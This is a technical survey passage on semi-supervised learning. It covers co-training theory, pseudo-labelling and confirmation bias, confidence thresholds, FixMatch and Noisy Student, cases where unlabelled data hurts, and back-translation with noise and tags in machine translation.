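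$$\Pr(\text{exactly one})\ge\varepsilon\,\min\big[\Pr(\text{both}),\ \Pr(\text{neither})\big]$$

where "exactly one", "both" and "neither" refer to *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub>. Suppose both learners are confident about 100 course pages and neither is confident about 700. With ε at 0.1, there must be at least 10 pages about which only one is confident. On those pages one learner can teach the other, which enlarges the confident sets for the next round. If there were none, the process would stop with most of the pages unlabelled.

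Expansion also explains why co-training takes many rounds in practice. Under full independence, even a tiny set of examples labeled confidently in one view is a representative sample in the other, so one round is enough. Balcan and colleagues describe data that form clusters in each view, with each cluster in one view connected to only three in the other. Independence fails badly here, but a label can still pass from cluster to cluster, a few at a time, if the connections are well spread out.

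In exchange, the learners must never be confident and wrong. Balcan and colleagues relaxed this condition in simulations with clusters of this kind, where 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the connections led to a cluster of the opposite class. Correct labels spread quickly at first and accuracy rose, but wrong labels later spread in the same way and accuracy fell. By their analysis, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, accuracy peaks when the share of positives correctly covered and the share of negatives wrongly covered add up to 1. Running the loop for too long is therefore risky even when the error rate is very low, and a small labelled test set helps in deciding when to stop.

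Later theory still relies on similar conditions. *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training* (2025) proves that the expected error shrinks geometrically towards a minimum over successive rounds, but the proof depends on standard co-training assumptions.

### Are two paraphrases two views?

Suppose a language model answers "How many minutes are there in a week?" and then "A week contains how many minutes?" Each answer could serve as a label for the other question, and a recent training method called Co-rewarding does roughly this. The paraphrases pass the sufficiency test, since either wording determines the answer, but they may well fail the independence test. If the model confuses a week with a day, it will probably answer 1,440 both times.

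Developers can use questions with known answers to test whether a mistake on one view makes the same mistake on the other more likely, given the correct answer. Suppose the views are two wordings of each question, and the model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong in each wording. If the errors were independent, it would get about 40 questions wrong in both wordings and 640 right in both. Keeping only the answers that match would then leave an error rate of at most 40 in 680, or about 6%. If instead the model gives the same wrong answer to both wordings on 150 questions and is right on both for 750, the same filter leaves 150 errors in 900 answers. That is about 17%, hardly better than the original 20%.

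Near-identical views can still be useful. In another of Balcan and colleagues' examples, the second view is a copy of the first with one randomly chosen coordinate redrawn. The data still expand, but more slowly as the number of coordinates grows. Similarly, a paraphrase changes only the wording. It can expose mistakes that depend on the wording, such as misreading an awkward clause, because the model may read the other version correctly. But the guarantee also requires learners that are never confidently wrong, and a model with a false belief about the length of a week violates that condition with either wording.

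Two paraphrases therefore provide only a partial second view. They help catch errors in how the model reads the question, but are poor at catching errors in what it knows. A program that multiplies 7 by 24 by 60 would be a much better check on this question, because any mistakes it made would have little to do with the model's.

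## Pseudo-labels, confirmation bias and confidence thresholds

Co-training needs two learners that make different mistakes. Most later work on neural networks uses a single network, or a teacher and student of the same kind, which doesn't guarantee this difference. Researchers studied the consequences mainly in image classification.

### Lee's pseudo-label loss

Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, trained one network on labelled and unlabelled images at the same time. The pseudo-label of an unlabelled image is the class to which the network gives the highest probability, and the network recomputes it after every adjustment of its parameters. Such a label is hard, meaning that it gives one class a probability of 1 and the others 0. The network minimises

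$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)}\ell(f(x),y)\;+\;\alpha(t)\,\frac{1}{n'}\sum_{(x',y')}\ell(f(x'),y')$$

Here *f* is the network, *y*′ is the pseudo-label of the unlabelled image *x*′, and *n* and *n*′ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled images in the current batch (the small group of examples used for one update). This is the usual self-training objective, except that the weight on the pseudo-labels, α(*t*), changes over time. In Lee's basic setting, it is zero for the first 100 passes through the data and then rises steadily to 3 at pass 600. The network therefore learns only from human labels until its own are reasonably good. Lee kept every pseudo-label and relied on this schedule, though later papers often credit Lee with a confidence threshold.

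Pseudo-labels cut the test error on handwritten digits from 21.89% to 16.15% with 100 labelled images, and from 3.72% to 2.80% with 3,000.

Lee explained the gain through entropy, a measure of how undecided a prediction is. For class probabilities *p*<sub>*i*</sub> it equals −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, which is zero when the network is certain and largest when all classes are equally likely. Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), had proposed training a classifier to maximise

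$$\sum_{\text{labelled}}\log p(y\mid x)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}\text{entropy}(x)$$

Grandvalet and Bengio reasoned that unlabelled examples carry the most information when classes barely overlap. A classifier that is sure about nearly every example has its boundary in a gap between dense regions, where it should lie under the smoothness assumption. They also showed that a form of self-training is a special case of their method, entropy regularization, with the weight λ on the entropy term set to 1. Lee called pseudo-labelling "in effect equivalent" to entropy regularization. In his test with 600 labelled digits, adding pseudo-labels reduced the average entropy on unlabelled images from 0.0349 to 0.0067.

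### A hard label at 60% confidence

Take a photograph to which a network gives a probability *p* = 0.6 of showing a cat and 0.4 of showing a dog. Training acts on the score *z* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is about 0.41 here. The hard pseudo-label is "cat", so the loss is −log *p*, and its slope is

$$\frac{d\ell}{dz}=p-1=-0.4$$

Training moves *z* against the slope. With a step size of 1, the first step raises *z* to 0.81 and *p* to 0.69, and the second raises *p* to 0.75. The calculation does not use the photograph's true label. The table compares this target with others for the same photograph.

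| Training target | Slope | *p*(cat) after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Hard pseudo-label "cat" | −0.40 | 0.69 |
| Lower entropy, no label | −0.10 | 0.62 |
| Soft pseudo-label: 0.6 cat, 0.4 dog | 0 | 0.60 |
| Human label "dog" | +0.60 | 0.45 |

A soft label keeps the network's probabilities instead of rounding them, so training on a soft label equal to the current prediction has no effect. Drawing the label at random from those probabilities also has no effect on average. The entropy row shows that Lee's equivalence is only approximate. Hard labels and entropy minimisation both push the prediction towards certainty, but when the prediction is exactly 0.5, a hard label pushes it hardest and entropy minimisation does not push it at all.

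If the photograph shows a dog, training on the hard label "cat" makes the model more confident in its mistake. Because the same parameters affect its other predictions, the model also becomes more likely to label similar dogs "cat", and those pseudo-labels reinforce the error. This is confirmation bias, in which a model trains on its own errors and becomes more confident in them. The same process makes self-training useful, because it also strengthens correct guesses made at 60% confidence. The outcome depends on whether correct guesses outnumber wrong ones among the examples that influence each other.

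### Measuring confirmation bias

*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) followed the process on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries. During training, the network became much more confident in its predictions on the images it got wrong.

Their baseline already used soft pseudo-labels, because these worked better than hard ones, but it still failed badly with few human labels. The pseudo-labels came from the previous pass through the data, and an entropy term in the loss pushed predictions towards a single class, so the soft labels were not the only reason mistakes persisted.

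They added two remedies. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions, which discourages extreme confidence. A blend of 70% of one photograph and 30% of another gets 70% of the first label and 30% of the second. The other remedy puts at least 16 human-labelled images in every batch of 100. With 500 labels among 50,000 images, an ordinary batch contains about one human-labelled image, so the pseudo-labels overwhelm it. The table gives the percentage of validation images the network misclassified.

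| Method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Soft pseudo-labels only | 52.44 | 11.40 |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 |
| Mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 |
| Both | 13.68 | 6.90 |

With 4,000 labels, mixup brought most of the improvement, but with 500, neither remedy was enough by itself. Repeating the human labels more could also hurt, as raising the minimum from 16 to 64 increased the error from 13.68% to 19.40%. The settings did not transfer reliably to other networks. On a different network design with 500 labels, the two remedies together left an error of 29.50%. A little dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced this to 14.14%, but more dropout raised it to 30.56%. Seed data, a good starting network and careful regularisation all matter, and a developer needs held-out human labels to find out which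 combination works.

### What a threshold keeps

Confidence filtering keeps a pseudo-label only if the model's confidence in it is above a threshold τ, as Yarowsky's algorithm did. Precision is the share of kept labels that are correct, and coverage is the share of all examples that the filter keeps. Raising τ usually increases precision but reduces coverage.

Three quantities determine both. Let π be the base rate, the share of all pseudo-labels that are correct before filtering. Let *t* be the true-positive rate, the share of correct labels that pass, and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of wrong labels that pass. Then

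$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f},\qquad \text{coverage}=\pi t+(1-\pi)f$$

Suppose a model labels 1,000 photographs and gets 700 right. If 80% of the right labels and 20% of the wrong ones pass a confidence threshold, the filter keeps 560 right labels and 60 wrong ones. Precision rises from 70% to about 90%, at a coverage of 62%. Now suppose a second model is equally accurate but assigns high confidence to more of its wrong labels, so that 60% of them pass. The filter keeps 560 right labels and 180 wrong ones, and precision is only about 76%. Coverage rises to 74%, so a developer who looked only at the number of confident labels would think the second model was doing better.

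The formula is easier to read as odds:

$$\frac{\text{right labels kept}}{\text{wrong labels kept}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

The filter multiplies the odds that a label is right by *t*/*f*. When right and wrong labels pass equally often, it only makes the training set smaller. Raising the threshold helps as long as it removes a larger share of the wrong labels than of the right ones. If a model's errors are habitual and confident, there may be no threshold that does this. The base rate matters just as much. On a harder task where the model gets only 30% right, the first filter would keep 240 right and 140 wrong labels, for a precision of 63%.

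Thresholds also favour easy classes. Suppose there are 500 pictures of aeroplanes and 500 of cats, and 450 aeroplanes but only 150 cats pass the threshold. The student then trains on three aeroplanes for every cat and becomes more likely to label an ambiguous picture an aeroplane. Fewer cats pass in the next round, even if all the labels kept in the first were correct. Blum and Mitchell avoided this by having their classifiers select pages from each class in a fixed ratio.

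### FixMatch

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined a threshold with consistency training, in which a network learns to give the same answer for different versions of one image. For each unlabelled image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Make a weakly altered copy, shifted slightly and perhaps mirrored, and have the network predict its class.
2. If the highest probability is at least 0.95, use that class as a hard pseudo-label. Otherwise ignore the image for now.
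3. Make a strongly altered copy, with changes such as rotation, distorted colours and a blanked-out patch, and train the network to give this copy the pseudo-label.

Training on a hard label for an unchanged image mostly makes the network more confident in its existing prediction. FixMatch takes the label from an easy version of an image, such as a picture of a cat, and trains the network to predict that label on a harder version, where it might well have missed the cat.

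With 250 labelled CIFAR-10 images, FixMatch had a 5.07% error rate, against 49.78% for plain pseudo-labelling in the same codebase. With only four labelled images per class, the better version of FixMatch averaged 11.39%. Sohn and colleagues also varied the confidence threshold on one set of 250 labels and measured the pseudo-labels at the end of training.

| Threshold | Images kept (%) | Kept labels that were wrong (%) | Test error (%) |
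|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.00 | 6.39 | 6.40 |
| 0.75 | 99.82 | 5.35 | 5.09 |
| 0.95 | 98.13 | 3.47 | 4.84 |
| 0.99 | 92.14 | 2.06 | 5.05 |

Sohn and colleagues conclude that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity, although the last row shows that increasing precision can reduce coverage too much. The threshold filters out most of what it rejects early in training. By the end, the network is at least 95% confident about nearly all the unlabelled images, and about 3.4% of all the unlabelled images have a wrong label at that level of confidence.

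The alterations mattered far more than the threshold. When Sohn and colleagues trained on weakly rather than strongly altered copies, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. When they used strongly altered copies to produce the labels, training broke down early. The student has to train on difficult copies, using labels the teacher produced from clear ones.

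The method still needed good labelled examples to start from. With one labelled image per class, median accuracy was 78% when the images were highly typical of their classes and 10% when they were outliers. Poor seed words had caused a similar problem for Yarowsky's algorithm with the word "sake".

The experiments also give indirect evidence about easy classes. Distribution alignment multiplies each class probability by the ratio between that class's share of the labelled data and its average share of the network's predictions, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If half the labelled pictures are cats and half are aeroplanes, but the network predicts "cat" only a quarter of the time, a prediction of 0.4 cat and 0.6 aeroplane becomes about 0.67 cat and 0.33 aeroplane. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, adding distribution alignment reduced FixMatch's error with 400 labels from 49.95%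 to 40.14%. The gain suggests that the predictions had drifted towards some classes, though the experiments didn't measure which classes the threshold had favoured. The method needs the labelled and unlabelled data to contain the classes in similar proportions.

### Noisy Student

In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) went back to a separate teacher and student. The teacher learned from the plentiful human labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It then labelled pictures from a set of 300 million, many of which belonged to none of those classes.

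Noisy Student kept only images with a confidence above 0.3. This is far below FixMatch's 0.95, but the two thresholds aren't directly comparable because Noisy Student's task had 1,000 classes and FixMatch's had ten. Noisy Student then took up to 130,000 images per class, choosing those with the highest confidence, and duplicated images in classes that had fewer. This produced 130 million training images, 81 million of them distinct, with the same number in each class.

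The student was at least as large as the teacher. It trained on the human labels and the pseudo-labels together, with altered images, dropout and random skipping of whole layers. The teacher ran on unaltered images without noise. The researchers ran this loop three times. Accuracy was 87.6% after the first round, 88.1% after the second and 88.4% after the third, which also used a higher proportion of pseudo-labelled images. The same network trained only on human labels reached 85.5%. On ImageNet-A, a set of images that are especially hard to classify, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 83.7%.

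The third row of the gradient table shows why noise is used. If a student with the same design receives the teacher's soft labels on the same clean images, it can copy the teacher, after which further training changes nothing. Xie and colleagues tested this with a smaller network that scored 84.0% when trained on human labels alone. Self-training with all the noise raised its score to 85.1%, compared with 84.3% without noise on the unlabelled images and 84.4% with noise added to the teacher. Most of the gain therefore depended on making the student's task harder than the teacher's, although a small gain remained without this.

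Xie and colleagues also report that, in their early trials on ImageNet, methods in which the network labels images for itself throughout training worked less well because the network's first labels are poor. FixMatch's threshold and Lee's schedule both delay the use of those labels. Noisy Student avoids the problem by fully training the teacher before using it to label images.

### Adding a test of uncertainty

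Filtering labels by a network's confidence depends on two properties of that confidence, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches how often the model is right, so 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Discrimination allows a threshold to separate right labels from wrong ones, while calibration makes a confidence of 0.95 correspond to 95% accuracy.

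Sohn and colleagues thought that better estimates of confidence and uncertainty would improve FixMatch. *In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling* (Rizve et al., 2021) introduced a filter that uses both. According to *An Uncertainty-Aware Pseudo-Label Selection Framework using Regularized Conformal Prediction* (2023), the filter accepts a pseudo-label only if its confidence is high and its uncertainty is low. To estimate uncertainty, the method runs the network several times on the same image with dropout on and measures how much the prediction varies. An image that scores 0.97, 0.96 and 0.98 would pass, while one that scores 0.99, 0.70 and 0.98 might fail. The method has separate thresholds for negative labels, which state that an image does not belong to a class, so an image can be useful even if the network cannot identify its class.

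This should lower *f* for mistakes that depend on a fragile combination of features. It is less likely to help with mistakes the network makes every time, because all the runs share parameters learned from the same data. A network that has firmly learned to call a certain kind of dog a cat will probably do so with or without dropout.

### When self-training removes errors

The student in Noisy Student outperformed its teacher even though its training labels included the teacher's mistakes. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei et al., 2020) gives conditions under which this happens. Two images count as neighbours if small alterations can make them nearly identical. The paper's argument has four premises.

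The first is expansion. Take any group *V* of images from one class, up to a certain size, and let *N*(*V*) be the group together with all its neighbours. For some number *c* greater than 1,

$$\Pr(N(V))\ge c\,\Pr(V)$$

within that class. No small group is cut off from the rest. Balcan and colleagues' condition for co-training expresses a similar idea, with a second view in place of neighbours.

The second premise is that few neighbouring pairs belong to different classes (separation). The third is that the student gives neighbours the same label (consistency). Finally, the teacher's labels must be good enough to begin with.

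A simplified case shows how these work together. Suppose a class contains 100 cats, and the teacher has labelled 80 of them "cat" and 20 "dog". Suppose also that the student is perfectly consistent and that expansion holds for every group smaller than the whole class. If the student labels a cat wrongly, it must also label that cat's neighbours wrongly, so the group of wrongly labelled cats has no neighbours outside itself. Expansion rules out such a group unless it is empty or contains all 100 cats. The student must therefore give all 100 cats the same label. "Cat" contradicts 20 of the teacher's labels, while "dog" contradicts 80, so the student that best fits those labels calls every cat a cat, including the 20 that the teacher got wrong.

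Wei and colleagues prove a more general result for deep networks. The student is trained to fit the pseudo-labels, with a penalty for inconsistent answers. If the data satisfy the expansion and separation assumptions, the student corrects errors in the pseudo-labels and achieves high accuracy on the true labels.

Each premise can fail in practice:

- If all the cats photographed at night form an island with no neighbours among the other cats, expansion fails. When the teacher calls them dogs, no correct label can reach them.
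- If an alteration changes what a picture shows, separation fails and wrong labels cross into another class. Sohn and colleagues mirrored images at random in every dataset except one of house numbers, where a mirrored digit may no longer be the same digit.
- If the student ignores consistency, it can fit all 20 mistakes. Plain pseudo-labelling has no defence against this.
- If the teacher labels 60 of the 100 cats as dogs, the same argument makes all 100 of them dogs. FixMatch's collapse with untypical seed images looks like an extreme case.

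The theory also helps to explain where the new information comes from. The person who chose the alterations knew that a tilted or discoloured cat is still a cat. Every pair of weakly and strongly altered copies brings that knowledge into training, even though the person labels none of them.

### When unlabelled data make a model worse

These guarantees depend on a correct assumption about which inputs belong together. Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models*, showed what can happen when a model's assumptions are wrong. They studied generative classifiers, which model how the inputs themselves arise as well as how labels depend on them. Researchers usually fit these models by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters θ that make the observed data most probable. If a share *s* of a very large dataset has labels, the fitted parameters approach the values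 that maximise

$$s\,\mathbb{E}[\log p(x,y\mid\theta)]+(1-s)\,\mathbb{E}[\log p(x\mid\theta)]$$

The first part is larger when the model fits inputs and labels together, and the second when it fits the inputs alone. If some value of θ matches the true distribution exactly, it maximises both parts, and unlabelled data can only help in the long run. If no value does, the two parts may be maximised by different values of θ. Adding unlabelled data reduces *s* and moves the model towards the value that maximises the second part, which may classify worse.

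*Risks of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Cozman and Cohen, 2006) gives a fictitious example in which a program has to predict a baby's sex from whether the mother craved chocolate and whether she gained less than 15 pounds. Half the babies are boys. The mother craves chocolate in 90% of pregnancies with a boy and 20% with a girl. Low weight gain depends only on the craving, and occurs in 20% of women who crave chocolate and 70% of those who do not. The best rule is to predict a boy if the mother craved chocolate and a girl otherwise, which is wrong 15% of the time.

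The model wrongly assumes that craving and weight gain are unrelated once the baby's sex is known. With enough labelled data, it still correctly estimates that 60% of women carrying girls and 25% of those carrying boys have low weight gain, and it arrives at the best rule.

The unlabelled records contain only cravings and weight gain. In 31.5% of them, the woman had no craving and gained little weight, but the estimates from the labelled records imply only about 25%. The model can account for the difference only through the baby's sex, so it exaggerates the connection between sex and weight gain. Its estimated rates of low weight gain move to 78% for girls and 7% for boys, which reproduce the 31.5% almost exactly. As a result, it now predicts a girl when a woman craved chocolate but gained little weight. Of every 1,000 pregnancies, 110 fit that description, and 90 of those babies are boys.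 The error rate rises from 15% to 22%, even though the model fits the unlabelled records better.

The same thing can happen with real data. On a database of census records, Cozman and colleagues found that unlabelled records helped a simple classifier when it had 30 labelled records, but harmed it when it had many more. Extra data can greatly improve a classifier that has few labels, even if the classifier's assumptions are wrong, but is more likely to harm one that already does well with its labels.

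Their proof concerns generative classifiers and does not cover neural networks trained with pseudo-labels. Grandvalet and Bengio compared a generative model with entropy minimisation on artificial data with two clusters, where the true class boundary ran through the middle of each cluster. The generative model's error rose steadily as they added unlabelled examples. Entropy minimisation did about as well as training on the labelled data alone, because they used human-labelled examples to choose λ, the weight on the entropy term. The best value was close to zero, which nearly switched the term off.

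Cozman and colleagues conjecture that any method that can benefit from unlabelled data when the model is correct may be harmed by it when the model is wrong. They recommend treating a rise in error as a sign that the model needs changing, and suggest that a few hundred well-chosen labels may be worth more than thousands of unlabelled examples.

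## Back-translation in machine translation

Unlike self-training, back-translation puts the machine-made text on the input side of each training pair. To build a German-to-English translator this way, a developer needs some parallel data and a supply of English text:

1. Train a reverse model, from English to German, on the parallel data.
2. Have it translate the monolingual English sentences into German.
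3. Pair each synthetic German sentence, as input, with the English sentence it came from, as output.
4. Train the German-to-English model on these pairs and the real ones together.

The design of the final model stays the same, and people wrote all the English it learns to produce.

### Errors in the input and errors in the output

Graça, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation*, worked out what this procedure optimises. Write *x* for a German sentence and *y* for an English one. An ideal training set would contain each pair as often as it really occurs, with probability Pr(*y*) Pr(*x* | *y*). Monolingual English text gives real samples of the first factor. The reverse model gives a substitute for the second, *q*(*x* | *y*). Apart from a correction for sentence length, training then minimises

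$$-\sum_y \hat p(y)\sum_x q(x\mid y)\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where *p̂*(*y*) is the frequency of *y* in the English text and *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the German-to-English model. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the minimum is at

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\hat p(y)\,q(x\mid y)}{\sum_{y'}\hat p(y')\,q(x\mid y')}$$

So the student learns to infer which real English sentence the reverse model probably translated. By the same calculation, a student trained with forward translation only learns to reproduce its teacher's probabilities.

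The German word "Gift" means poison, so a reverse model might well mistranslate the English "gift". Suppose the English text contains "It was a gift" 90 times and "It was poison" 10 times, and the reverse model always translates the second correctly, as "Es war Gift". If it also produces "Es war Gift" for one in thirty of the gifts, the student's training data pairs that input with "It was poison" 10 times and "It was a gift" 3 times, and the student learns that the correct translation is more likely. If the reverse model makes the mistake every time, the data contains 10 correct pairs and 90 wrong ones, and only the real pairs can stop the student from learning to translate "Gift" as "gift". Garbled German that nobody would write does less harm, since the student will rarely be given similar text to translate. In all these cases the student still produces fluent English, though the meaning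 may be wrong.

Burlot and Yvon (2018), in *Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They took systems trained on about four million sentence pairs from other text and adapted them to the proceedings of the European Parliament, using nearly two million sentence pairs in which the input, the output or neither was synthetic. The table gives BLEU scores on one test set of proceedings.

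| Parliamentary pairs added | English to French | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.25 | 21.36 |
| Real input, synthetic output (forward translation) | 31.93 | 21.97 |
| Synthetic input, real output (back-translation) | 33.30 | 23.00 |
| Real input, real output | 35.10 | 26.74 |

Forward translation gave only about a third of the gain from back-translation here. But the last two rows have identical outputs, so the remaining gap of 1.8 points for French and 3.7 for German must come from the synthetic inputs. The synthetic English was shorter than human English, with simpler syntax and fewer rare words, and its word order followed the target language more closely.

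### The experiments of 2015

Sennrich and colleagues first tried a simpler method than back-translation, pairing real German sentences with an empty input (one placeholder word). They mixed these pairs in equal numbers with real translation pairs, and English-to-German scores rose by 0.4 to 0.5 BLEU for a single model. With too many empty-input pairs, the model began to "unlearn" its use of the source sentence, because an empty input trains it to predict each German word only from the German words before it.

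They then had a German-to-English model translate 3.6 million German sentences, which took about a week on one graphics processor. Adding the resulting pairs to the 4.2 million real ones raised English-to-German scores by 2.8 to 3.4 BLEU. Another week of training on the real pairs alone brought no improvement, so extra training time does not explain the gain.

Some of the benefit did not require new text. For Turkish to English, Sennrich and colleagues had only 320,000 real pairs. Back-translating the English half of those pairs raised the average score by 1.7 BLEU, probably because a second version of each input made the small training set harder to memorise. Back-translating new English sentences raised it by 2.7. Adding new back-translated text also made the English-to-German system's output more natural. Among the German words it produced that were absent from its parallel data, the share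 that were natural German rose from 74.9% to 82.5%.

Developers of older phrase-based systems, which assemble translations from stored word sequences, had already used back-translation. In Sennrich and colleagues' comparison, the synthetic pairs improved a phrase-based system by 0.7 BLEU on news articles and a neural system by 2.9. The phrase-based system already contained a separate language model trained on the monolingual German text, so the German sentences added less.

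One experiment tested how good the reverse model has to be by back-translating the same German text in three ways and training an English-to-German system on each version. Two of these were greedy search, which picks the most probable word at each step, and beam search, which keeps several promising partial translations and chooses one at the end.

| How the German text was turned into English | BLEU of the reverse system | BLEU of the final system |
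|---|---|---|
| No back-translation | – | 23.6 |
| Baseline model, greedy search | 22.3 | 26.0 |
| Baseline model, beam search | 25.0 | 26.5 |
| Model itself trained with back-translation, beam search | 28.3 | 26.6 |

A six-point gain in the reverse direction improved the final system by only 0.6 points, as one would expect if most of the benefit comes from the real German output.

Back-translation tolerates a weak reverse system only up to a point. Burlot and Yvon also trained a reverse system on 50,000 pairs, and it scored 18.86 from French to English, compared with 31.10 for their best reverse system. Its back-translations raised the English-to-French score on parliamentary text only from 31.25 to 31.55, and lowered the score on news articles from 33.06 to 31.99.

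The input does not always have to be a translation. Burlot and Yvon copied German sentences to the input side, marked the copied words as German, deleted some and shuffled the rest. Training on these scrambled copies gave an English-to-German score of 22.92 on parliamentary text, almost the same as the 23.00 from back-translation. The method worked less well for French, scoring 31.87 against 33.30 for back-translation. When they replaced every input word with a dummy, the French score fell to 30.89, below the baseline. It seems that the input has to carry some information about the output, but for some language pairs a scrambled copy works nearly as well as a translation.

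### How to write the source sentence

Early users of back-translation generated the source sentences with greedy or beam search, reasonably assuming that the reverse model's best translation would make the best training data. In *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2018) found that deliberately worse translations worked better. They added 24 million synthetic sentence pairs, generated in several ways, to 5.2 million real English–German pairs. Sampling draws each word at random according to the reverse model's probabilities, so it sometimes picks an unlikely one. A restricted version draws only from the ten most likely words. Another method adds noise to the output of beam search by deleting a tenth of the words, replacing another tenth with a filler, and shuffling the words by up to three places.

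The table gives the final systems' average BLEU on five test sets and the perplexity of the source text, which measures how unpredictable the text is to a language model trained on human-written sentences. A perplexity of 75 means that each word is, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 75 equally likely words.

| Source text | Average BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No synthetic pairs | 31.00 | – |
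| Beam search | 31.78 | 72 |
| Sampling from the ten likeliest words | 32.94 | 87 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 33.51 | 500 |
| Beam search with noise | 33.43 | 2,824 |
| Human sentences, for comparison | – | 75 |

Edunov and colleagues concluded that beam search produces overly regular text. It always favors the most common phrasing, so the student sees few of the ways people might express the same thing. The student also learned the beam-search pairs quickly. After five passes through the data, its perplexity on their German side was below 2, so it had little left to learn from them. Sampled and noised sources made the task harder, and Edunov and colleagues argued that these sources also prepared the student for natural variation in word order and word choice.

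The figures only partly fit this explanation. Beam-search text is barely more predictable than human text, while the two most successful kinds of source text are far less predictable than human text. Some of the sampled sentences were also wrong. One, about fairness in political debate, began with "Mr President", which had no counterpart in the original.

Errors of this kind matter more when the reverse model is weak. Edunov and colleagues repeated the comparison with less parallel data. With 640,000 real pairs, sampling still beat beam search. With 80,000, the reverse model scored only 13.5 BLEU, and beam search was better. At that level, even the most probable translation is poor, and sampling probably makes it much less related to the target sentence.

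They also compared how much synthetic and real pairs help. Starting from 640,000 real pairs, they added either the rest of their parallel data or the same target sentences with back-translated sources. The synthetic pairs brought 83% as much gain as the real ones on news articles, and 67% as much on a mixture of text types. When they generated the sources with beam search, it helped a lot to show the student each real pair more often than each synthetic one, but this was unnecessary with sampling or noise.

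Graça and colleagues did not find the same advantage for sampling. They trained a reverse model on one million German–English pairs and used it to back-translate the English side of another 4.9 million. The final German-to-English system scored 40.1 on the 2018 test set when the back-translations came from beam search and 37.9 when they came from unrestricted sampling. They traced part of the problem to label smoothing, a common training technique that moves a little probability from the correct word to all the others. It shifted about 7% of the probability to words outside the hundred most likely, so sampling picked such words fairly often. When they sampled only from words with a probability of at least 10%, the score recovered to 39.8. Whether sampled source sentences help therefore depends on how much probability the reverse model gives to bad translations.

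### Tags and the rival account of noise

Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, proposed a different explanation for why noise helps. Back-translated pairs contain good target-language text, but their sources have traits of machine translation, such as following the target language word for word. A model that cannot tell synthetic sources from real ones applies what it learns from both to every sentence it translates. Noise, such as scrambled word order and missing words, makes the synthetic sources easy to recognise, so the model can treat them separately.

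If this is right, a plain label should work equally well. Caswell and colleagues put a reserved symbol, or tag, at the start of every back-translated source sentence. Real training sentences had no tag, and neither did the sentences that the finished system had to translate. The next table gives their average English-to-German scores on six test sets, using 24 million synthetic pairs. (They calculated BLEU differently from Edunov and colleagues, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.)

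| Training data | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 32.05 |
| Real pairs and plain back-translations | 33.12 |
| Real pairs and noised back-translations | 34.70 |
| Real pairs and tagged back-translations | 34.83 |
| Real pairs and back-translations with both noise and tag | 34.52 |
| Plain back-translations only | 31.20 |
| Noised back-translations only | 30.28 |
| Real pairs and back-translations, all noised | 32.07 |
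| The same, with a tag on the back-translations | 33.53 |

The tag does not make the source sentences more varied, yet it produced the same gain as noise. Adding noise to tagged sentences gave no further gain. In the last two rows, the real sources are noised too, so noise no longer distinguishes them from the synthetic ones, and most of its benefit disappears. Adding a tag restores the distinction and raises the score by about 1.5 points.

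The rows without real pairs are weaker evidence. Noise lowered the score there by 0.9, although it should have raised it if variety were valuable in itself. But that model was trained only on scrambled sentences and tested on normal ones, which could hide some benefit from variety. In another experiment, Caswell and colleagues added noise to every source sentence in the real pairs, without any back-translation, and the score on one test set fell from 28.1 to 25.6. This shows that noise does surprisingly little damage, as it must if the tagging account is right, but it doesn't show what benefit noise has.

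Results for other languages also favour tags. In English to Romanian, with only 600,000 real pairs, noise lowered the back-translation system's score from 32.6 to 32.0, while tagging raised it to 33.0. In English to French, with 41 million real pairs, plain back-translation lowered the average from 32.8 to 29.2, and tagging raised it to 34.1. The French result comes from a single run of each system, and Caswell and colleagues suspected a flaw in their set-up because Edunov and colleagues had reported higher scores.

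The system trained on plain back-translations tended to match each output word with the source word in the same position, a sign of word-for-word translation. The system trained on tagged back-translations did this much less on real sentences. Attaching the tag to real test sentences lowered its scores by 2.9 BLEU on average and made it copy more source words unchanged into its output, as happened in the back-translated pairs. The tag therefore seems to make the model imitate its synthetic training data.

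Marie, Rubino and Fujita (2020), in *Tagged Back-translation Revisited*, examined those habits by dividing test sentences according to their origin. Some were originally written in the source language, while others were human translations into it. Translated text tends to be simpler and more standardised than original text, a style known as translationese, and machine translations have much the same qualities. With plenty of parallel data, plain back-translation lowered BLEU on original text in every test, while usually raising it on translated text. The largest drop was on English sentences from 2014 that the system had to translate into French:

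| Training data | BLEU on original English text |
|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 38.2 |
| Real pairs and plain back-translations | 26.1 |
| Real pairs and tagged back-translations | 39.7 |

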